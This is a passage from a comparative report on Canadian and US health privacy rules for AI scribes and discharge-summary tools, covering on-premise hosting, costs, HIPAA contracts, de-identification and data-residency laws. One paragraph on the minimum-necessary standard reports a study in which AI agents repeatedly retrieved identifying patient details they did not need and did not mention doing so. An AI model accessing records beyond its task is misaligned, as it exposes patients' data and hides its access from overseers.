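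The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since. In late 2026 the strongest are only months behind the best closed models, and resellers offer both. EUrouter's *Microsoft Foundry (Sweden Central)*, for example, advertises the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro alongside OpenAI's GPT-6.2. The largest open-weight models need a substantial server, but a hospital can now also choose models with around 120 billion parameters, about 15 times the Calgary limit, that may fit on a single high-end processor.

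A small clinic can also buy a finished product that runs locally. The vendor profiles in Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123* include Aegira Scribe, which by default does all its processing on a device at the clinic and keeps no audio or transcript after the session.

### A working system in Bonn

University Hospital Bonn, in Germany, runs an open-weight model as an official service for more than 10,000 employees. Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026) describe the setup in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*. Staff use a chat page on the hospital's internal network. The model runs on one server with eight Nvidia A100 processors, in a part of the network with no route to the internet. Monitoring software shuts the system down if a forbidden outside connection becomes possible.

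For the pilot, the hospital used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At 16 bits per weight, the model would need more than 1,300 gigabytes of memory, and the server's eight processors have 640. Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, made the model fit. At four bits, a common setting, it needs about 336 gigabytes. This setup does not send patient data to China, because the hospital runs its own copy of the model on a server that cannot make outside connections.

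In July 2025, 22 radiologists, most of them still in training, used the system for a week. They could choose from ten ready-made prompts. They rated the results and reported any critical errors, meaning mistakes that could have harmed a patient if left uncorrected. They reported no critical errors for six of the tasks, including translating reports and simplifying them for patients.

Drafting a conclusion from the findings was the riskiest task. Three of the 16 radiologists who tried it saw a critical error, and two of those three saw several. Models did best when they only had to reword an answer already in the text, a distinction that can help hospitals choose a first use. Writing a note from a transcript is closer to rewording than to diagnosis, but the model still has to choose what matters.

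The pilot was small and relied on busy radiologists to notice errors. The server never had more than two requests at once, so the results do not show how well it would cope with thousands of staff. It produced about 25 tokens (words or fragments of words) per second for each user, and the radiologists gave its speed a median of 7 out of 10. Nowak and colleagues suggest speeding it up with newer processors or smaller recent models, such as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-120b.

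### What each option costs

Suppose again that each doctor records 20 visits a day, or 4,400 a year. A ten-minute conversation at 150 words a minute comes to about 2,000 tokens. Instructions and a note template add 1,000, and the reply adds another 1,000, including any hidden reasoning the vendor bills for.

EUrouter lists GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model, at US$9.60 per million input tokens and $48 per million output tokens. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much. These prices are for processing in the European Union, and Canadian prices may differ. On Astra, each note costs 2.9 cents for input and 4.8 cents for output, or 7.7 cents in total, which comes to $338 per doctor per year.

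A hospital's own server would cost $160,000 a year, however many doctors use it. This assumes a purchase price of $300,000 spread over four years ($75,000 a year), $75,000 a year for half of a technician's time, and $10,000 a year for electricity and cooling.

| Arrangement | Monthly cost per doctor, 50 doctors | Monthly cost per doctor, 500 doctors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol, model only | $7 | $7 |
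| GPT-6.2 Astra, model only | $28 | $28 |
| Hospital's own server, model only | $267 | $27 |
| Commercial scribe, complete product | $99–600 | $99–600 |

On these assumptions, the server becomes cheaper than Astra at about 470 doctors and cheaper than Sol at about 1,900, though its capacity could change this result. Five hundred doctors would need about 350 tokens per second on average over an eight-hour day, equivalent to 14 simultaneous users at Bonn's speed. Servers can handle many requests at once, and a smaller model would be faster, but the hospital would have to test this and would probably want a second server in case the first failed.

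The model is only a small part of the price of a commercial scribe. The rest covers speech recognition, software, support, connections to the record system and profit. Alberta's tool cost less than $30 per physician per month for web servers, transcription, the language model and storage. Vaid and colleagues calculated that this was 70 to 95 per cent less than commercial prices of $99 to $600. Their estimate excludes the cost of the staff who built and maintain the system, which AHS can spread over many physicians but a three-doctor clinic cannot.

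A $600 monthly licence may be worth the money. A doctor who saves 2.1 hours a week for 44 weeks saves about 92 hours a year, so the licence costs roughly $78 per hour saved. If the true saving is closer to two hours a year, even the cheapest licence is hard to justify on time savings alone.

### What local hosting leaves for the hospital to do

A hospital that runs its own model doesn't have to negotiate with a model vendor or worry about the vendor's abuse log, training clause or changing list of subcontractors. If the server and its backups stay in Alberta, the hospital doesn't need the out-of-province agreement either. A US warrant served on a cloud company would not produce the transcripts.

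An Alberta hospital still needs a privacy impact assessment, and Health Shared Services must assess the tool before staff in the provincial agencies can enter patient data.

A hospital that hosts its own model is responsible for securing it. Nowak and colleagues warn that local hosting does not rule out leaks, because the system depends on open-source software that may contain flaws or malicious code, and staff can misconfigure it. Chat histories and server logs also create new collections of patient data that the hospital must protect and delete. Bonn's data protection officer required a written assessment and a 30-day limit on stored chats. The information security officer required a live audit, and staff must pass a course on AI before they can log in. A Canadian hospital should expect similar requirements. Many small hospitals do not have the staff to do this work, and a well-run Canadian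 cloud region may protect their patients' data better than a poorly maintained local server.

Running a model on a nearby server doesn't make it more accurate, and physicians must still check every note. A hospital can ask the vendor of a commercial scribe for test results, but it has to test its own model, and test again whenever it changes models. In Alberta, if the hospital hires a company to maintain the system and lets it see patient data, that company is an information manager, and the hospital still needs an agreement with it.

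Keeping the data in-house can also tempt a hospital to keep more of it. Vaid and colleagues describe the 2,800 hours of audio from Alberta's pilot as a research asset that AHS could use to study transcription errors and how doctors talk to patients. The pilot had research ethics board approval, but Alberta's privacy commissioner wants clinics to delete recordings once a clinician has checked the note. A hospital that plans to keep them needs to justify that in its PIA.

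## How a US hospital adopts the same tool under HIPAA

Suppose a community hospital in Ohio wants an AI scribe that sends transcripts to a model vendor. Unlike an Alberta custodian, it doesn't have to file anything with a regulator before using the tool. It has to sign the contract HIPAA requires with the scribe company, analyse the security risks and keep the paperwork. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose Office for Civil Rights enforces HIPAA, normally asks for those documents only when it investigates a complaint or a breach.

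Three federal rules apply. The Privacy Rule limits how the hospital may use and disclose patient information, the Security Rule covers how it protects electronic information, and the Breach Notification Rule sets deadlines for telling patients about a breach. All three concern protected health information (PHI), meaning identifiable health information that a covered organisation or its vendor holds.

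### Who has to comply

HIPAA applies to "covered entities": health plans, clearinghouses that process billing data, and health care providers who carry out certain billing and payment transactions electronically. Nearly every hospital qualifies, though a therapist who never bills an insurer may not.

The scribe company is a business associate because it handles PHI on the hospital's behalf. The model vendor is one too, as the scribe company's subcontractor, and so is the cloud company that stores the notes. In its cloud computing guidance, HHS considers a cloud company a business associate even if it holds only encrypted data and has no key. Customer-held keys may hinder a warrant under the CLOUD Act, but a business associate contract is still required.

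Some vendors would prefer to count as "conduits", like the postal service, because HIPAA does not treat conduits as business associates. HHS limits that exception to companies that only transmit information and store it no longer than transmission requires. A model vendor also processes the transcript to generate a reply, so it is almost certainly not a conduit, even if it promises zero retention. The status of a network company that decrypts requests on their way to the model is less clear, and the scribe company would be safer with a business associate agreement.

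A hospital violates HIPAA if it lets a cloud company handle PHI without a business associate agreement (BAA), even if nobody misuses the data. HHS cites its settlement with Oregon Health & Science University, which had stored the records of more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without a BAA. The hospital has the same problem if a nurse pastes a chart into a consumer chatbot not covered by a BAA. The chatbot company may have a defence if it did not know it held PHI and corrected the problem within 30 days of when it knew or should have known.

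### What the business associate agreement must contain

Section 164.504(e) of the federal health regulations sets the terms of a BAA. HHS summarises them in ten points. The agreement must:

1. set out how the vendor may, and must, use and disclose PHI;
2. forbid any other use or disclosure, unless the law requires it;
3. require appropriate safeguards, including compliance with the Security Rule;
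4. require the vendor to report breaches and unauthorised uses;
5. require it to supply PHI when patients ask for copies, corrections or a list of disclosures;
6. hold the vendor to the Privacy Rule when it performs one of the hospital's duties under that rule;
7. open the vendor's relevant practices and records to HHS;
8. require it to return or destroy PHI when the contract ends, if feasible;
9. bind subcontractors to the same restrictions;
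10. let the hospital end the contract if the vendor violates a material term.

None of the ten terms concerns location. The ninth requires the scribe company to hold its subcontractors to the same terms, so the hospital signs with the scribe company, which signs with the model vendor. The hospital needs no agreement with the model vendor, but it should ask for confirmation that the second contract exists, because a scribe company that uses an ordinary developer account may never have requested one.

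The limit on what a vendor may do with protected health information (PHI) matters most for language models. A hospital generally cannot authorise a vendor to do something with PHI that the hospital itself could not lawfully do. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists two exceptions. The hospital may let the vendor use PHI for the vendor's own "proper management and administration" and combine several clients' data for analyses that relate to those clients' health care operations.

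A model vendor could plausibly fit its abuse monitoring into the first exception, for "management and administration", because preventing abuse is part of running a platform. Training a commercial model is much harder to fit, because improving software for future customers is product development. Reading the exception broadly enough to cover training would leave the limit on use with little meaning. The regulation does not mention training, so the BAA should expressly forbid it.

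The eighth point has an exception for information the vendor cannot feasibly return or destroy. The vendor may keep that information if it continues to protect it and uses it only for the purposes that make return or destruction infeasible. A vendor that had trained a model on the transcripts might invoke this clause, which is another reason to settle the question of training at the start.

HIPAA gives HHS access to the vendor's records, but it doesn't give the hospital a right to audit the vendor or see its security documents. HHS leaves customers to negotiate for those rights. If the hospital learns of a pattern of serious violations by the vendor, it must take reasonable steps to stop them and, if those fail, end the contract where feasible.

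A BAA signed now also has to allow for a change in the Privacy Rule. From 19 July 2027, hospitals will have 15 days instead of 30 to answer a patient's request for records, with one extension of up to 30 days (Hellman, 2026, *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*). Agreements that complied before 19 November 2026 can keep their old terms until 18 January 2028 at the latest. A hospital that signs its first scribe contract in December 2026 has missed that cut-off and should include the shorter deadline in the contract, in case the scribe company holds notes that the patient can request.

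### What AI companies sell to hospitals

Vendors call some products "HIPAA-eligible", which means the company will sign a BAA covering them. The term is not an official status. HHS says it does not endorse or certify any technology, so a "HIPAA certified" badge on a scribe's website comes from a private company or from the vendor itself.

All the large model vendors offered HIPAA-eligible services by 2026. OpenAI signs BAAs on request for the API services that qualify for zero retention, and in January 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for hospitals. Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare the same month. Microsoft includes a BAA in its standard terms for business customers that HIPAA covers. Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud let customers accept a BAA online, and each lists the services its BAA covers.

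A hospital should check that its BAA covers each feature it plans to use, as well as the product. A vendor's BAA may cover text generation but exclude web search, a connector to another company's software, or a feature still in testing. BAAs don't cover personal accounts, so a doctor who uses a personal ChatGPT account has no BAA even if the hospital does. If the BAA depends on zero retention and a developer switches to a service that saves conversations, the hospital may lose its contractual protection without noticing.

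### Using patient information without asking

The Privacy Rule lets a hospital use and disclose PHI for treatment, payment and health care operations without the patient's authorisation. Treatment includes providing and coordinating care, and operations include quality improvement, staff training and general administration. Drafting a visit note falls under treatment, and checking a sample of notes for errors falls under operations. So HIPAA does not require the Ohio hospital to ask patients before it sends their words to a model vendor that works for it.

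The hospital must give patients a notice of its privacy practices and follow it, but HIPAA does not require the notice to mention AI. Hospitals must currently try to get written acknowledgement that the patient received the notice. Hellman reports that the November 2026 changes remove this requirement.

Using the tool in therapy needs more care because HIPAA gives special protection to psychotherapy notes, which are a mental health professional's notes on a private counselling conversation, kept apart from the rest of the record. The definition covers notes "recorded (in any medium)", so a therapist who files an AI transcript separately may have created psychotherapy notes. Most uses of those notes need the patient's written authorisation.

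#### The minimum-necessary standard

Even for a permitted purpose, the hospital must make reasonable efforts to use and disclose only the minimum PHI necessary. The exemption for treatment is narrower than many clinicians believe. It covers disclosures to a health care provider for treatment and requests by one, such as a surgeon asking a family doctor for a patient's history. HHS's *FAQ 208* confirms that a hospital's own uses of information for treatment are not exempt, although the hospital has wide discretion over who gets access and may let doctors open entire records.

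A scribe company is not a health care provider, so sending it a transcript does not fit the exemption on its face. The hospital should limit what it sends. A note about a sore knee requires the conversation and perhaps the medication list, but not ten years of psychiatric history. Ohio State University tells its staff that where the standard applies, they need a specific justification to use a whole medical record.

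The standard is harder to apply when the software chooses what to read. An AI agent connected to the record system may open files the task does not require and mention none of them in its answer. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) found that three of five models tested on synthetic records repeatedly retrieved identifying details they did not need. A hospital that deploys agents should therefore check the access logs as well as the answers.

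### State laws on recording and AI disclosure

The oldest state laws that add to HIPAA's requirements for a scribe govern the recording of conversations. Ohio lets one participant record without telling the others. California and Florida generally require everyone's consent to record a private conversation, which a medical visit normally is. A hospital system that operates in several states will find it simplest to ask every patient for consent.

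Newer laws concern AI itself, and most of them leave out the ordinary scribe:

| State | Since | What the law requires | Does it reach a scribe that only drafts notes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (AB 3030) | January 2025 | A disclaimer on AI-generated messages to patients about clinical matters, unless a licensed provider has reviewed them | No, unless it also writes to patients |
| Texas (SB 1188) | September 2025 | Disclosure when a practitioner uses AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations | Probably not |
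| Texas (HB 149) | January 2026 | Disclosure by the provider when AI is used in health care | Unclear |
| Illinois (HB 1806) | August 2025 | Written notice and consent before AI assists with a recorded or transcribed therapy session | Yes, in therapy |

Texas's HB 149 is unclear because its health care clause refers back to a duty that applies to government agencies whose AI systems interact with consumers. A private hospital could argue that the clause does not apply to it, or that a scribe listens to patients without interacting with them. Disclosure is so easy that few hospitals will want to test either argument.

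California exempts a hospital from the disclaimer requirement if a nurse reads an AI-drafted reply to a patient's question before sending it. The exemption encourages a check that hospitals want anyway, although a nurse who approves 200 drafts a day may not read them closely.

### The security risk analysis

The Security Rule requires the hospital to make an "accurate and thorough assessment" of the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its electronic PHI, and to reduce those risks to a reasonable level. The hospital must also review its safeguards when its operations change, such as when it adds a scribe.

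For the scribe, the hospital would trace where the data goes and choose a safeguard for each risk, as an Alberta clinic does in its PIA. A stolen clinician password is a likely problem, so the hospital might require a second login step. An outage threatens availability, so doctors need another way to write notes. The scribe company and the model vendor must each do their own risk analysis.

The HIPAA Security Rule takes an organization's size and costs into account, so a rural clinic need not match a university hospital's safeguards. Some safeguards are "required" and others "addressable". The hospital must adopt an addressable safeguard if it is reasonable and appropriate. Otherwise, it must document why not and use an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable. Encryption is addressable, but a hospital would struggle to justify sending unencrypted transcripts over the internet.

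The analysis requires less than a PIA. It deals with security, so the hospital does not have to justify recording the visit or show that a less intrusive method would not work. It may also miss the best-known weakness of language models, which is that they make things up. The Security Rule defines integrity as freedom from unauthorised alteration or destruction, and a scribe that invents a drug allergy has not altered a record without permission. A hospital could therefore complete its risk analysis without testing whether the notes are accurate.

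The hospital must keep its documentation for six years, and an investigator may ask for it after an incident. In June 2026, for example, HHS (2026) announced a settlement with the employee health plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts after a ransomware investigation. Review after an incident leaves hospitals free to move quickly, but it also means that a poor analysis can go unread outside the hospital for years.

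#### The stalled overhaul

HHS proposed a much more demanding Security Rule on 6 January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Higgins and Hafkey (2026), in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, list its main requirements. It would:

- end the distinction between required and addressable safeguards;
- expand the requirements for encryption and multi-factor login;
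- require an inventory of technology and a map of the network;
- make hospitals update their risk analysis at least once a year;
- require penetration tests every year and vulnerability scans every six months;
- make hospitals get written verification each year that their business associates have certain technical safeguards in place.

The last item would affect AI purchasing most. Hospitals can currently rely on a vendor's promise in the BAA, but every scribe company and the model vendor behind it would have to produce evidence annually.

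The proposal is still pending after the change of government but has made little progress. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Health Data Rule Update Targeted for Finish in 2026* (2025) reported in August 2025 that HHS planned to finish the rule by May 2026. HHS has since moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the rule from the final rule stage to "long term actions". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) takes the new date as a sign that HHS still intends to finish, but notes that such dates are only projections.

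Industry groups object to some of the drafting. The EHR Association, which represents companies that make medical record software, points out in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the encryption clause would require hospitals to follow "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. A hospital could not be sure in advance that it complied. But a rule that named today's standards would go out of date, and HHS has not amended the current rule since 2013. Until it does, a hospital can get much of the same protection by writing annual verification into its contracts.

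### When something goes wrong

Under HIPAA, any unauthorised use or disclosure of PHI is presumed to be a breach unless the hospital does a risk assessment showing a low probability that the information was compromised. The assessment must cover at least what the information was, who received it, whether anyone actually saw it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk.

The scribe might put part of one patient's conversation into another patient's note. If the doctor notices and deletes it, the mistake probably falls within an exception for inadvertent disclosures between authorised staff of one organisation. If the doctor signs the note and the second patient reads it on the hospital's website, the presumption of breach applies.

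The hospital must notify affected patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach involves more than 500 residents of a state, it must also tell the news media there. If the breach affects 500 or more patients, the hospital must notify HHS at the same time as the patients. For smaller breaches, it may report to HHS after the end of the year. The Ontario hospital whose liver specialists Otter.ai recorded wrote to patients 85 days after the meeting. Under HIPAA, that would have been 25 days late if the hospital had discovered the recording on the day of the meeting.

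Vendors have their own 60-day limit for reporting a breach to the organisation they work for. If a model vendor, a scribe company and a hospital each take the full 60 days, a patient might wait 180 days to be told. The wait is shorter if the vendor is legally the hospital's agent, because the hospital's 60 days then start when the vendor discovers the breach. Contracts commonly say that the vendor is not an agent, so a short reporting deadline in the BAA is the better protection. HHS's sample agreement suggests adding one.

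If the vendor encrypted the data to the standard HHS specifies and the key is safe, nobody has to send a breach notice. That exception can cover a stolen backup of finished notes, but not an intruder who reads transcripts while the model is processing them.

### HIPAA has no residency rule

HIPAA does not require PHI to stay in the United States. HHS's cloud guidance, which Mintz's *HHS Publishes Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* (2016) dates to 7 October 2016, allows a hospital to use a cloud company that stores PHI on servers abroad if the hospital signs a BAA and follows the rest of HIPAA.

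HHS adds that the risk varies with where data is stored. Storage overseas may expose data to more hacking or make US privacy protections harder to enforce, and the hospital must account for this in its risk analysis. HHS last reviewed this answer in December 2022.

According to HHS, the HIPAA rules contain no special requirements for PHI that a business associate processes or stores abroad. This covers inference, which is a form of processing. HIPAA would therefore allow the Ohio hospital to send its transcripts to a model in Toronto or Dublin. The hospital would have to record why the risk was acceptable but, unlike a Quebec hospital, would not have to assess the foreign country's privacy law.

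### American rules that do restrict location

Other American laws and contracts limit where patient data may go. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, written in response to the 2016 guidance, government bodies and third parties may impose their own requirements on offshore contractors. Since then, two large states have passed storage laws, and the Justice Department has restricted transfers to certain countries.

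| Rule | In force | Whom it binds | Main limit | Storage in Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, SB 264 | July 2023 | Providers that use certified electronic record systems | Offsite patient information must stay in the continental US, its territories or Canada | Allowed |
| Texas, SB 1188 | January 2026 for storage | Covered entities, which Texas defines more broadly than HIPAA | Electronic health records must stay in the US or its territories | Not allowed |
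| Medicare Advantage guidance | Since 2007–08 | Private insurers, which pass terms on to hospitals | Insurers must report offshore subcontractors and attest to safeguards | Allowed, but counts as offshore |
| Medicaid contracts | Varies | State contractors and sometimes hospitals | Some states forbid offshore work | Depends on the state |
| Justice Department bulk data rule | April 2025 | US persons, including hospitals and vendors | Bans or restricts giving bulk sensitive data to countries of concern | Allowed |

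#### Florida and Texas

Florida's law covers information held by a cloud company or other subcontractor as well as by the provider. A Miami hospital that stored its AI notes in London would break the law, whatever its contract said. Hospitals and other state-licensed facilities must also sign an affidavit of compliance when they apply for or renew a licence. The legislature passed the storage rule as part of a package aimed mainly at Chinese influence, but the rule bars storage in Britain and Germany as well as in China.

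Texas passed its law in June 2025. The storage requirement took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to older records too, so a hospital that already had records abroad had to bring them back. Unlike Florida, Texas makes no exception for Canada.

Both laws were written for stored records and fit language models imperfectly. They require information to be "physically maintained" in permitted places. If a model in Ireland processes a transcript without storing it, a hospital could argue that no information was maintained there. That argument is weaker if the vendor keeps an abuse log or a cache. It is also uncertain whether a raw transcript counts as an "electronic health record" in Texas before a doctor turns it into a note. A hospital in either state can avoid the dispute by choosing inference in the United States, which every large vendor offers.

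Unlike Nova Scotia's ban, neither storage clause expressly forbids people abroad from viewing records kept in the United States. A scribe company with support staff in India might therefore comply with both.

#### Medicare and Medicaid

The federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, does not ban hospitals from using foreign servers. Under its guidance, private insurers that offer Medicare Advantage plans must report subcontractors outside the United States and its territories that handle members' PHI, and attest to the protections in place. To comply, insurers often add clauses to their hospital contracts that may require hospitals to give notice or get approval before using offshore services. The Ohio hospital could therefore need an insurer's permission to use a scribe hosted in Toronto.

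Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, has rules on offshore work that vary by state. In 2014 HHS's inspector general found that 15 of 56 state and territorial Medicaid agencies had requirements on sending administrative work offshore, and four of those prohibited it. The count is old and covers the agencies' own administrative functions, so hospitals have to check their current Medicaid contracts. A hospital that treats patients from several states may have to follow the strictest state's rules.

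#### Countries of concern

The Justice Department issued its bulk data rule in January 2025 under a 2024 executive order. As issued, the rule names China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela as countries of concern. It also covers companies at least half owned by those countries or their residents, wherever the companies operate.

The rule applies to health data on more than 10,000 Americans within 12 months, and to biometric identifiers, including voice prints, on more than 1,000. A busy hospital's scribe would pass the first threshold quickly. The hospital may not sell or license that data to a company from a country of concern. To hire such a company as a vendor, the hospital must follow federal security requirements designed to keep the company from accessing the data.

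The rule still covers data that has been encrypted or de-identified. A scribe company that removed patients' names and licensed 50,000 transcripts to a developer in Beijing might satisfy HIPAA and still break the rule. The rule restricts access to data, not the use of Chinese software, so an American hospital could still run DeepSeek's published model on its own server, as Bonn did. Sending the same transcripts to DeepSeek's own service could break the rule.

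### De-identified data and training

Once a hospital or its vendor has de-identified patient information under HIPAA, the Privacy and Security Rules no longer apply to it. HIPAA then allows a vendor to train models on the data, combine it with other hospitals' data or sell it, without asking patients. Section 164.514 provides two ways to de-identify data.

The first method, safe harbour, requires removing 18 types of identifier for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, addresses, telephone numbers, record numbers, full-face photographs, and finger and voice prints. Dates connected with the patient may show only the year. The hospital or vendor must also not actually know that the remaining information could identify the patient.

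Safe harbour works well for a spreadsheet, where someone can delete the column of names, but it is much harder to apply to conversation. A patient might say, "my husband coaches the Wooster girls' team", which names a place smaller than a state and gives a strong clue to a relative's identity. Suppose 10,000 transcripts contain eight identifying details each. Software that removes 99 per cent of the 80,000 details would leave 800, and any transcript containing one would fail the checklist. Original audio would also be a poor candidate for safe harbour.

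The second route is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk of identifying anyone is "very small", considering who will receive the data and what other information they could reasonably obtain. The expert must document the method and the result. This route suits transcripts better because it allows a small remaining risk, but much depends on the expert's judgement. HHS sets no numerical limit and does not license experts, and the vendor that wants the data often pays for the opinion.

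A vendor needs the hospital's permission to use either route, because de-identifying PHI is a use of PHI. In its sample agreement, HHS advises the parties to specify whether the vendor may de-identify information, and suggests also specifying the method and the permitted uses of the result. Hospitals should look for this clause first because, as in Alberta, a ban on training with identifiable information does not cover de-identified data.

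A vendor would generally need each patient's written authorisation to train on identifiable transcripts for its own product development. HIPAA also forbids selling PHI without authorisation, and a sale includes disclosing PHI in exchange for indirect payment. If a scribe company offered the hospital a lower price in return for identifiable transcripts, the discount could turn the arrangement into a sale.

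The Privacy Rule also gives little protection once de-identified data has left the health system. A record becomes PHI again if a hospital re-identifies it, but HIPAA usually doesn't apply to a data broker that does the same. California has partly filled that gap by prohibiting most re-identification of patient data de-identified under HIPAA. Elsewhere the hospital has to forbid re-identification by contract, and the protection depends on every later recipient accepting the same term.

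### What HIPAA leaves out

HHS's *Business Associates* explains that, by law, the Privacy Rule applies only to covered entities, and that vendors come under HIPAA because they work for one. A person who describes chest pain to a consumer chatbot is dealing with neither a covered entity nor its vendor. The chatbot company may hold the same facts as the hospital's chart, but its own privacy policy will largely determine whether it can train on them.

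Patients can also move their records out of HIPAA's protection by having a hospital send them to a personal health app. The Privacy Rule changes published in November 2026 require the hospital to send an electronic copy when it can readily do so. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit agency, gives 19 January 2027 as the effective date, and hospitals have six more months to comply. Hughes (2026), in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*, reports that HHS expects patients to get their records faster and providers to coordinate care better.

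Those benefits are real, particularly for a patient whose four specialists use four record systems. But an app that the patient chose and that does not work for the hospital is normally not a business associate, so HIPAA stops applying to the copy of the records it receives. If the app passes that copy to a language model, neither the app developer nor the model provider needs a BAA.

Other laws still apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps to tell users about unauthorised disclosures. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, goes further by requiring consent for many uses of consumer health data. An Ohio patient has the federal protections but no equivalent state law, so a blood test result may have strong legal protection in the hospital's record system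 and much less on the patient's phone.

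## The same tool in Calgary, Toronto and Houston

A discharge summary tells a patient's family doctor about the hospital stay, including the diagnosis, treatment, medicines and any follow-up. Doctors usually write it at the end of the stay from dozens of separate notes, which makes it an obvious job for a language model. The doctor clicks a button, the software sends the chart to a hosted model, and the doctor corrects and signs the draft the model returns.

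This tool does not record anyone, so the rules on consent to recording do not apply. However, it sends far more patient information than a scribe does. The chart from a two-week stay may contain a psychiatric consultation, a history of drug use and remarks about relatives. The HIA, PHIPA and HIPAA all limit how much a hospital may send, so the software should send only the notes needed for the summary, without the patient's name or health number.

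This section compares three versions of the tool. In the first, a doctor pastes the chart into a personal account with a consumer chatbot. In the second, the hospital has a contract with a vendor that stores and processes the chart in Virginia. In the third, the hospital has the same contract, but storage and inference are in Montreal. Both contracts forbid the vendor to use the chart for its own purposes, including training. The Calgary hospital belongs to a provincial health agency. HIPAA covers the Houston hospital because it bills insurers electronically.

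| Hospital | Version | Outcome | Deciding rule | Documents | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calgary | Consumer account | Barred | Agency policy allows only public information in unassessed tools, and the HIA requires a vendor agreement | None would be enough | None available |
| Calgary | Contract, Virginia | Allowed on conditions | Written agreement for information leaving Alberta | PIA, information manager agreement with out-of-province terms, patient notice | Health Shared Services assesses the tool, and the commissioner receives the PIA before launch |
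| Calgary | Contract, Montreal | Allowed on conditions | The same agreement, because Montreal is outside Alberta | The same | The same |
| Toronto | Consumer account | Barred | PHIPA: the company has purposes of its own, so the hospital needs a ground for disclosure | None would be enough in practice | None available |
| Toronto | Contract, Virginia | Allowed on conditions | PHIPA: the vendor works only for the hospital | Vendor agreement, and a PIA that the commissioner expects | None required |
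| Toronto | Contract, Montreal | Allowed on conditions | The same | The same | None required |
| Houston | Consumer account | Barred | HIPAA: no business associate agreement (BAA) | None would be enough | None available |
| Houston | Contract, Virginia | Allowed on conditions | HIPAA: a signed BAA | BAA, security risk analysis, possibly notice of AI use | None required |
| Houston | Contract, Montreal | Barred if the vendor stores records there, unclear if it only processes them | Texas storage law | A BAA and risk analysis would not cure it | None available |

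None of the nine is allowed without conditions. The consumer account fails in all three cities because nobody has bound the chatbot company to protect the chart. In theory, a Toronto patient's express consent could provide the missing legal ground for disclosure, but the hospital would still have to protect the information, and it could do little to protect it under consumer terms. A Houston doctor might remove the identifiers, since HIPAA does not cover de-identified data. But HIPAA's checklist method leaves only the year in each date, and a family doctor needs to know when the operation was.

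Moving the server from Virginia to Montreal changes very little for the two Canadian hospitals. The Calgary hospital still needs its out-of-province agreement, though the section on risks should be easier to write. It could drop the out-of-province terms only if the vendor stored and processed everything in Alberta. In Toronto, the vendor's role matters more than its location, and the hospital stays responsible either way. Feferman's *Why vendor contracts are not enough* describes a 2026 decision in which Ontario's commissioner held a medical centre accountable for the proper destruction of paper charts that a storage company kept for it.

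The Toronto hospital may also have duties under Ontario's Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act. Goodis (2026), in *Health Privacy Law In Canada*, reports that the act now requires hospitals to publish information about their use of AI, manage its risks and ensure human oversight. The hospital should check which of these duties are in force and what the regulations add.

### Canadian servers and Texas law

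HIPAA would let the Houston hospital use the Montreal service, but the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* restricts where patient records can be stored, and it expressly covers records that a cloud company stores. If the vendor saves the chart or the draft summary in Montreal, the hospital breaks the law, whatever its contract says.

Unlike Nova Scotia's ban, the Texas rule has no exception for a patient's consent or an official's approval, but it does not expressly cover access from abroad. Katten's *New Texas Law on Storage of Health Care Data* notes that an earlier draft of the bill would have made Texans' records inaccessible to anyone outside the United States, but legislators dropped this from the final version.

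The Texas legislature considered a ban on foreign access but did not pass one, which helps a hospital whose vendor reads the chart in Montreal and keeps nothing. The act does not define "electronic health record" or "physically maintained". Goodwin's *New Texas Law Regulates Use of EHRs and AI Tools* (2025) still considers it unclear whether the law allows offshore processing through read-only access, and advises organisations to make sure they can confine processing to the United States.

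Goodwin points out that the Texas law's definition of a covered entity could include businesses outside the state that process Texans' health information, so a Montreal company with Texan customers might itself be liable. The Texas Medical Association's *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access* advises doctors to ask their record vendors where patient data is stored. The law exempts nursing homes and several other kinds of facility, so a Houston nursing home could use the Montreal service under HIPAA alone.

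Two other parts of the law apply even to the Virginia version. Only people who need a Texan's record for work related to treatment, payment or health care operations may access it. A model vendor's employee who reads flagged prompts to catch misuse may not qualify, so the hospital should have human review turned off. The law also requires doctors who use AI for diagnosis to disclose that use and review what the AI wrote. This rule probably covers a tool that proposes a follow-up scan, but probably not one that only summarizes the chart.

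### Whether Canadian rules are stricter than HIPAA

Wang and colleagues write that "the Canadian government" has stricter privacy regulations than HIPAA, and that these complicate the use of cloud tools such as GPT, which may send patient information abroad. The provinces write most of these rules, so whether they are stricter than HIPAA depends on the province and the subject.

| Subject | Calgary | Toronto | Houston |
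|---|---|---|---|
| Review before launch | PIA, filed with the commissioner | PIA expected, but no filing | Security risk analysis, kept on file |
| Training on identifiable charts | Barred, even with consent, on BLG's reading | Needs the patient's consent | Needs the patient's written authorisation |
| Test for de-identified data | Nobody can readily ascertain who the patient is | Very low risk of re-identification | 18 identifiers removed, or an expert finds a very small risk |
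| Storage abroad | Written agreement | No separate rule if the vendor works only for the hospital | Barred for health records |
| Telling patients about a breach | If there is a risk of harm, as soon as practicable | After any loss, theft or unauthorised use, at the first reasonable opportunity | Within 60 days, unless the risk of compromise is low |

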